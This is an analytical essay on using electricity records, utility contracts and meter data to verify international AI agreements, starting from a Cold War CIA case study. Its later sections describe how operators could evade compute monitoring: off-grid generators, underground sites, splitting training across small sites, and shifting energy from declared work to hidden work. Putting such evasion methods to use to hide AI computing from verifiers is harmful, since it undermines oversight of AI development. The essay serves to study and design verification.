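In August 1958 Charles Reeves, who had controlled Boston's power supply before joining the CIA, found a photograph in the Soviet magazine *Ogonyok* of a control room with a diagram of the Urals power grid on its wall. The Soviet Union made much of its material for nuclear weapons in the Urals. Henry Lowenhaupt, who worked with Reeves in the CIA's Nuclear Energy Division, describes how Reeves used the photograph to estimate the power supply of three atomic sites in *The Decryption of a Picture*, a secret 1967 article that the agency later released.

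The CIA wanted these estimates because a plant's output of weapons material is proportional to the electricity it uses. One of the sites, at Verkh Neyvinsk, enriched uranium by *gaseous diffusion*, which pumps uranium gas through a long series of barriers and needs a huge, steady supply of power. The Soviet government classified information about electricity in the Urals. *Cold War Atomic Intel* recounts that it also hid the atomic plants by building them in closed cities in dense forest and leaving the cities off maps. Censors covered the names and meters on the diagram before *Ogonyok* published the picture.

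Reeves started with a hydroelectric station near Perm because its transmission lines on the wall matched a diagram in a Soviet trade journal. Published reports of new lines led him from there to a substation at Sverdlovsk and then to other power plants. He could check his reading of the symbols for two of these plants, because a British delegation had seen five generators at one and eight at the other in 1957, the same numbers that Reeves counted on the wall.

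Reeves then looked for large substations that no city needed, which he took to be the atomic sites. A Soviet book celebrating 40 years of electricity in the Urals helped him identify the one at Verkh Neyvinsk. It mentioned a 102-mile line from a power plant at Nizhnyaya Tura to Sverdlovsk, but when Reeves measured 102 miles along the railroad, he reached Verkh Neyvinsk. Photographs from a reconnaissance balloon later showed that the line bypassed the one large industrial town on its route, so the power plant had to be supplying the atomic sites.

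Reeves counted ten lines into Verkh Neyvinsk. He used the layout of the network and the output of the plants connected to it to estimate how much power the lines carried. In April 1959 he put the supply to Verkh Neyvinsk at 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15 percent. He estimated 150 MW, plus or minus 30 percent, for the plutonium complex at Kyshtym and up to 100 MW for an unidentified site near Nizhnyaya Tura.

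Three months later, a U-2 spy plane photographed Verkh Neyvinsk. CIA analysts concluded from its pictures that Reeves's estimate was only about 10 percent too high, which would put the true figure near 900 MW. Clouds covered Kyshtym, so the analysts could not use the flight to check his less certain estimate there.

The photograph was essential but useless without other sources. Reeves recalled using 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, as well as delegation reports, accounts from returning prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. Soviet engineers and publishers had their own reasons to write about new lines and generators, and the censors could not stop readers from combining facts that looked harmless separately. Meanwhile, the CIA's economists were trying to estimate the atomic sites' use by subtracting ordinary consumption from the region's total generation,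 and managers doubted that either method would work.

Both methods work better for very large loads. The CIA's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR*, a later study based partly on satellite photographs, estimated the region's generating capacity at about 6,500 MW. Verkh Neyvinsk used roughly a seventh of that, enough to need several power lines and much of a power plant's output. Reeves's estimate for Verkh Neyvinsk had a 150 MW margin of error, more than twice the 65 MW planned for the Utah Data Center, so an analyst using his methods could miss a data center of that size.

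### Whether a captive power plant would leave the same trace

A *captive* power plant supplies a single user, here a data center. In Utah, such a plant would have eliminated the electricity sale that state legislators wanted to tax. The construction documents would probably have contained even more information, because contractors would also have needed to know the size of the generators. A government that used only military engineers and cleared contractors could keep those documents secret too.

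Kyshtym, in the Urals, got most of its electricity from a nearly captive power station at Argayash, which had seven turbines. Reeves could identify Argayash on the wall diagram because it was part of the regional grid, and other stations provided backup for Kyshtym. There would have been no reason to show an isolated plant on the diagram, but a site that relies on one needs its own spare generators.

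Governments sometimes announce such plants themselves. In September 1958, during a Geneva conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy, the Soviet Union revealed that it had opened an atomic power station in Siberia. According to Lowenhaupt's *Somewhere in Siberia*, information about this station became the key to understanding how the country produced plutonium for weapons.

An unannounced plant still takes up space and gives off heat. *Mission to Birch Woods*, an account of early efforts to photograph Soviet atomic plants from the air, explains that the photographs were expected to provide information on the plants' size, electricity use and cooling water. Aerial photographs would provide similar information about a data center with its own generators, although cloud or an underground site could hide it.

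Fuel use and pollution can also produce records, as a much larger project in Utah illustrates. According to Axios' *3 things to know about Utah's massive proposed data center* (2026), MIDA is backing Stratos, a proposed data center campus with up to 9 GW of gas-fired generation, more than twice the state's average electricity consumption of 4 GW. The Ruby interstate pipeline would supply the gas. Utah's governor and MIDA have promised that the project will follow environmental laws, so it should need air permits.

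Stratos may also leave the kind of tax record that the NSA resisted. The Military Installation Development Authority (2026) put an ordinance to tax energy in the project area on its board's agenda. Axios reports a rate of 0.5 percent instead of the usual 6 percent. At that rate, each $1 million of tax revenue would represent $200 million of taxable energy. An analyst would need to know whether the tax applied to the gas, the electricity or both before converting that amount to load.

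These records exist because Stratos is a private development on land where a state authority can collect taxes. A captive plant on a closed military base might produce only some of them. US air-pollution law generally applies to federal facilities, but the president can grant exemptions. A small nuclear reactor would need neither a gas pipeline nor a permit for combustion exhaust. The US Army plans to put such reactors on its bases under its own regulatory authority, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's public files might not cover them.

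### Military work in commercial clouds

An armed force that rents computing from a commercial cloud may leave no separate record of the electricity that computing uses. Since 2022 the Defense Department has bought cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a group of contracts worth up to $9 billion through 2028. When the work runs in a provider's own data center, its electricity use is included in that company's total with other customers' use. Moving work from a military data center to the cloud could lower the Defense Department's reported electricity use even while its computing grew.

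Microsoft has operated cloud regions for the Defense Department in Virginia and Iowa. The two largest entries in its site table, Boydton and Des Moines, are in the same states. The table doesn't separate military from civilian work, or even one cloud region from another, so an analyst can't tell whether either entry includes military servers or how much power any such servers use.

The contract value suggests that the military share could be small. Spread over five and a half years, $9 billion is about $1.6 billion a year. A supplier of AI computing needs roughly $6 billion a year per gigawatt to recover its construction and equipment costs, so $1.6 billion would pay for about 270 MW, or about 3 percent of the combined average load of Google and Microsoft. The true figure could be higher if ordinary servers cost less per megawatt, but it is probably lower because the $9 billion is a ceiling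 and also covers software and support. These contracts exclude other military and intelligence purchases, some of them classified.

When military and commercial users share a campus, outsiders can know its total load without knowing the military's share. The Utah Governor's Office's *FAQ on Stratos Project* (2026) lists AI, cloud computing and "mission-critical defense operations" among the campus's planned uses. News From The States reports that MIDA officials have cited defense goals as a reason for their involvement. If the campus opens, its gas purchases and tax payments could help an analyst estimate the site's total power use, but not how much of it is military.

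## What the records are worth to a verifier of an AI agreement

A verifier would probably also have satellites, intelligence agencies and perhaps a right to inspect. Contracts and company reports can add a good deal to these sources when a party has declared a data center, but very little when an army has hidden one.

### Energy in existing verification proposals

Wasil and colleagues describe how a state could monitor another country's energy use, either by obtaining its grid data through espionage or by using devices that measure activity on the grid. The verifier would then use a data center's energy consumption to estimate how many computing operations it performed. They warn that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations, and that an operator could disguise its energy use. As a precedent, they cite economists who have compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption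 to argue that the official figures were too high.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes using power data to test whether a list of declared data centers is complete. Information about a country's electrical infrastructure could reveal sites missing from its list. But this information has strategic value, so governments may not want to share it. The report suggests that a secure computer could compare one side's declarations with the other's estimates without showing either side the other's data. Even then, a verifier could design its questions to extract unrelated secrets, and the inspected state could learn how much the verifier already knew.

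Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers. Their main reason is distributed training, in which several distant sites train one model together. A project that needs 100,000 H100s could use 20 sites with 5,000 each. Each site would need about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and Scher and Thiergart think this is too little to reveal a secret site. A state could afford to split the work even if doing so raised the cost by 30 percent. Fewer than 20 factories make the chips, so a verifier could follow each chip from production. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor data center construction, but they expect chip tracking to be more reliable.

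The energy evidence in all three proposals consists of grid measurements or intelligence about the grid. None relies on PPAs, utility contracts or company reports to estimate energy use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists open-source information only as a less robust supplement to its six main methods, which include devices attached to chips and whistleblower programs.

Some later work gives company records a larger role. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, five of which include power monitoring, and lists company documents, building permits and sales records among the ways to find hidden facilities. As evidence, it cites Epoch AI's work on 20.2 million AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to an owner but identified the facilities housing just 15 percent, partly because it looked only for large sites. Such sources are evidently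 better at showing who owns chips than where the chips are.

*AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, comes closest to a verification system built on public records. It proposes combining grid-connection requests, electricity data, permits and procurement records, much as banks combine records to detect money laundering. The author describes the idea as very raw and has not tested it.

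How useful these records would be depends on how much computing an agreement covers. According to a comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets its monitoring threshold at 16 H100s. Those chips would draw about 23 kilowatts, too little for any PPA or sustainability report to reveal. Anthony Aguirre's proposal, also in the comparison, would prohibit systems faster than 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching that speed would take about 100,000 H100s, which would draw about 145 megawatts, and a single site that size would normally need its own substation.

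### Checking a declared site

Suppose a government declares the invented data center from earlier sections at 40 MW. A verifier could compare that number with the site's utility contract, its metered electricity use and its entry in the company's site table. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Comparison | Expected for 40 MW | Ask a question if | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|---|
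| Contracted capacity | About 40 MW | Above 57 MW | The owner plans more buildings |
| Annual electricity, upper limit | Up to 245,000 MWh | Above 263,000 MWh | The servers are unusually busy |
| Annual electricity, lower limit | At least 168,000 MWh | Below 84,000 MWh | The halls are still filling up |
| Site table against utility meter | Nearly equal | More than 5 percent apart | The two cover different buildings or dates |

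Under the 70 percent minimum bill used earlier, a customer with 57 MW under contract would pay every month for the full 40 MW that the declared site could draw. Few customers would accept that unless they planned to expand.

The expected range for annual electricity uses load factors of 0.48 to 0.70. The upper threshold uses 0.75, the highest value in the modeling of AI training sites that Guidi and colleagues cite. A reading above the site's physical maximum of 350,400 MWh would contradict the declaration outright. Setting the lower threshold at half the bottom of the expected range is a judgment call. The 5 percent in the last row is also a judgment call, although billing meters are usually accurate to within about 1 percent.

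A low reading could be as serious as a high one. A declared stock of 20,000 H100s would need about 29 MW at full power. If the site averaged 5 MW, chips might be idle, or the owner might have moved them to an undeclared location or be running some of them on its own generators.

The table leaves out PPAs, because counting one as supply to the site would produce mismatches at honest operators.

The same test works on Microsoft's entry for Boydton, where the load averaged 355 MW. If the United States declared 400 MW of capacity there, the load factor would be 0.89, high enough to justify a question. If it declared 600 MW, the load factor would be an ordinary 0.59. Before asking, the verifier would have to check that the declaration and the entry covered the same buildings.

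An operator could hide a lot of computing even at a site that passes. The invented data center averages 24 MW, so its operator could add 6 MW of undeclared load before reaching the upper threshold. At a PUE of 1.2, that would run about 3,400 H100s. A 600 MW site with Boydton's load could add 95 MW, enough for about 54,000 H100s. The verifier could reduce this margin by asking for the site's own load factor from earlier years and questioning sudden changes.

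### What a missing record proves

Finding no record of a data center is evidence against its existence only to the extent that a real one would have left a record. Suppose, for illustration, that a verifier thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a region contains an undeclared data center, then searches the public records and finds nothing.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 such regions, 100 contain a data center. If the operators are private firms and 80 percent of their sites leave a record, a search finds 80 data centers and misses 20. The 900 regions without a data center also have no record, so 20 of the 920 regions without a record contain a data center. Finding no record thus lowers the probability that a region contains one from 10 percent to about 2 percent.

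If the operators are military and only 5 percent of their sites leave a record, the search misses 95 of the 100 sites. The probability is then 95 out of 995, or about 9.5 percent, so the verifier has learned almost nothing. In general, if the starting probability is *p* and a share *d* of real sites leave a record, the probability after an unsuccessful search is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

Nobody has measured *d* for either kind of operator. Epoch AI's estimate that its database covered 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2026 is a rough starting point. Using 0.45 for *d* would lower the 10 percent to 5.8 percent. The true rate for a deliberately hidden site must be lower, because the owner would try to avoid leaving the records researchers look for. A site's size also matters. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI warning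 that some sites are too obscure to appear in news, rumors or existing databases, and that many sites below 100 MW could add up to significant computing.

Adding a second method can help much more than searching the same records for longer. Suppose satellite images would reveal 90 percent of military data centers above a certain size. If the verifier searched both images and records and found nothing, the probability would fall from 10 percent to about 1 percent, almost entirely because of the images. The 90 percent figure is also invented, but Koopmanschap and Barten report that one image classifier found every data center above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four of the smaller ones.

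That calculation assumes that the two methods fail independently, but a government that paid to hide a data center from satellites would presumably also keep it out of utility dockets. An underground data center with its own power plant could escape both methods, so the true probability would be above 1 percent.

Whether 1 percent or 9.5 percent is low enough is a political decision. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban on nuclear tests, but seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The Americans wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviets would allow three. War on the Rocks points out that these numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government was willing to accept, not seismology. The two governments settled on a treaty that left out underground tests.

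### Whether the records cover the wrong operators

Public records cost little to obtain, and a verifier can read them without anyone's permission. Outside accountants review some of the totals. The records are harder to falsify when independent parties hold matching information. To understate the load of an American data center, an operator might have to deceive or recruit its utility, its accountants and its lenders, and any of their employees could report the fraud.

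A government can also show public records to other countries. Harack and colleagues describe a dilemma for states that discover a violation through spying, because revealing the evidence may also reveal how they got it. A state that found the same violation in a utility filing could cite the filing openly.

One objection is that these records mostly describe listed companies in countries with active regulators and journalists, which are the operators least likely to run a secret AI program. The Federation of American Scientists likewise warns against relying exclusively on company publications. The objection seems right for a hidden military site, and the accountants' reviews do little to address it because they test the figures a company reports and do not search for data centers unconnected to that company.

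The objection is weaker for declared sites, because a government that wanted to break an agreement might use existing computing. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone had about a quarter of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. A government could order a company to set aside part of such a fleet, which would be faster than building a secret data center. The company's electricity records wouldn't reveal the order, but they would help the verifier judge how much computing inspectors needed to account for.

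Tracing the chips of large companies also reduces the number that could be elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten start with the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI had not traced to an owner, and judge that further work could trace most of them. That would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. This limit is very high, but it would be much higher without the companies' disclosures.

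An agreement could also make these records less reliable. Microsoft now has little to gain from understating the electricity it uses at Boydton. If an agreement capped the site at 600 MW, Microsoft might have a strong reason to understate its use or stop publishing the table. Records from before an agreement would be especially valuable as a baseline, so a verifier should save copies of them.

The uneven coverage could also cause trouble in negotiations. Chinese officials can look up Microsoft's largest locations, while American officials can find only a company-wide total for China Mobile. The United States might reasonably ask China to declare more than its companies publish, so that both sides have comparable information.

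### Open sources in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has long combined inspections with public information. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), states declare the amount and location of all their nuclear material, and inspectors check those declarations by measuring material, comparing buildings with their declared layouts and keeping facilities under surveillance. Wasil and colleagues write that the agency also uses satellite images to evaluate states' declarations and plan inspections.

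Published documents have led the IAEA to undeclared activities. In 2004 its staff noticed papers by Egyptian nuclear scientists that suggested work Egypt had not reported. Inspectors then visited and took samples, and Egypt acknowledged that it had failed to declare some material and experiments. The papers gave the agency a reason to investigate, but it needed access to find out what had happened.

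A utility contract could serve the same purpose in an AI agreement as those papers, but only if the verifier had a declaration to compare it with and a right to follow up, as the IAEA did. No comparable body receives declarations about AI data centers, so if an outsider finds a surprising load today, nobody has a duty to explain it.

Electricity is also less direct evidence than nuclear material. Enriched uranium is itself what a nuclear agreement controls, while a 10 MW load could belong to a data center, a cold-storage warehouse or a paper mill. Cryptocurrency mines also draw large loads, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 137 mining sites in the United States alone, some as large as 500 MW. Chips are a closer equivalent to uranium, which supports Scher and Thiergart's preference for tracking them.

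Nuclear history also suggests that evidence from electricity use can lose its value as technology improves. The Soviet plant at Verkh Neyvinsk was conspicuous because gaseous diffusion needed so much power. Modern centrifuges need roughly a fiftieth as much for the same enrichment, so a small secret plant can run on an ordinary industrial connection. AI chips are also becoming more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continued for five years, computing that takes 10 MW today would need about 1 MW.

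### A duty to declare contracts and meter data

An agreement could require each party to declare the supply contracts, generators and meter readings of every data center above a certain size. The verifier would then receive details that companies and utilities now redact. A contract would show the site's delivery point, contracted capacity and ramp schedule, often years before the load appeared. Hourly meter readings would show its peak load.

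For the invented data center, the annual total of 210,240 MWh is consistent with a capacity of 34 to 50 MW. With declared records, the verifier would also see a 30 MW peak and a 40 MW contract. It could use the readings to set a lower limit of 30 MW on capacity and compare the declared 40 MW directly with the contract, without assuming a load factor.

A duty to declare would also make an undeclared data center a violation in itself. The verifier would only have to show that the building existed and exceeded the size limit, which is much easier than proving what its chips had computed. The parties could treat a refusal to answer questions similarly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests defining non-cooperation as a procedural violation, so that a state could not benefit from withholding evidence.

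Meter readings alone are weak evidence of how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this on Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. The energy needed for one operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator could run its declared work efficiently and use the saved energy for hidden work, and the total would still look normal.

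They divide the largest amount of hidden computing that a power reading cannot rule out by what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. In the worst case, this ratio was 1.16. It can exceed 1 because the hidden work might use a faster format. The worst-case figure is an upper bound that an operator may not be able to reach, but one evasion schedule achieved a ratio of at least 0.41. With the tightest additional restrictions, including the ability to rerun the declared work under observed conditions, the bound fell to 0.059. Meter data is therefore much more useful when the verifier also has access to the software.

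Power readings may be better at showing what kind of work is running than how much. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a meter outside the chips can detect training hidden among inference (running a finished model). The method detects synchronous training, in which chips go through each step together. The best evasion technique in the study escaped detection in about one run in seven after a day, but it needed 93 percent more computing to get the same result. This is compatible with the finding of Kimpson and colleagues, who used total energy to study how much computing ran. Annual or hourly totals would almost certainly be too coarse to detect individual training steps, so an agreement would have to specify how often the meters take readings.

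The value of meter data depends partly on who reads the meters. National regulators and utilities could read them cheaply, but a government that owns the utility could change the numbers. Kimpson and colleagues assume a meter that the operator cannot tamper with. International inspectors could install such meters and seal them, as the IAEA seals containers of nuclear material. IAEA seals carry unique identifiers and show whether anyone has opened the container.

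Proposals differ on whether governments would agree to share the data. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* treats electricity data as less sensitive than most intelligence and easier to share. It would allow domestic authorities or an international body to visit a site whose power use looked unusually high. Harack and colleagues are more cautious because they consider data on the whole electrical system. A single data center's annual total reveals little, but a map of every large load in a country could reveal where its military bases are. A workable rule might give international inspectors detailed readings for declared data centers and only regional totals for everything else.

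Military sites would be the hardest part to negotiate. If the parties copied the European Union's exemption for data centers used for defense, the agreement would leave out the sites that public records reveal least about. They could instead require disclosure of only the location and maximum capacity of military data centers, and allow short-notice inspections when another party had grounds for suspicion. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows such inspections.

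The duty would also have to cover generators and their fuel, because an operator can keep a site off the public grid entirely. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding a site this way is relatively straightforward at any scale. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, with electrical outputs from tens of megawatts to the low hundreds, and think a state could secretly supply hundreds of megawatts to a group of hidden data centers. A state that did so would also leave those sites out of its declaration, so the verifier would have to find them through satellite images, informants or missing chips.
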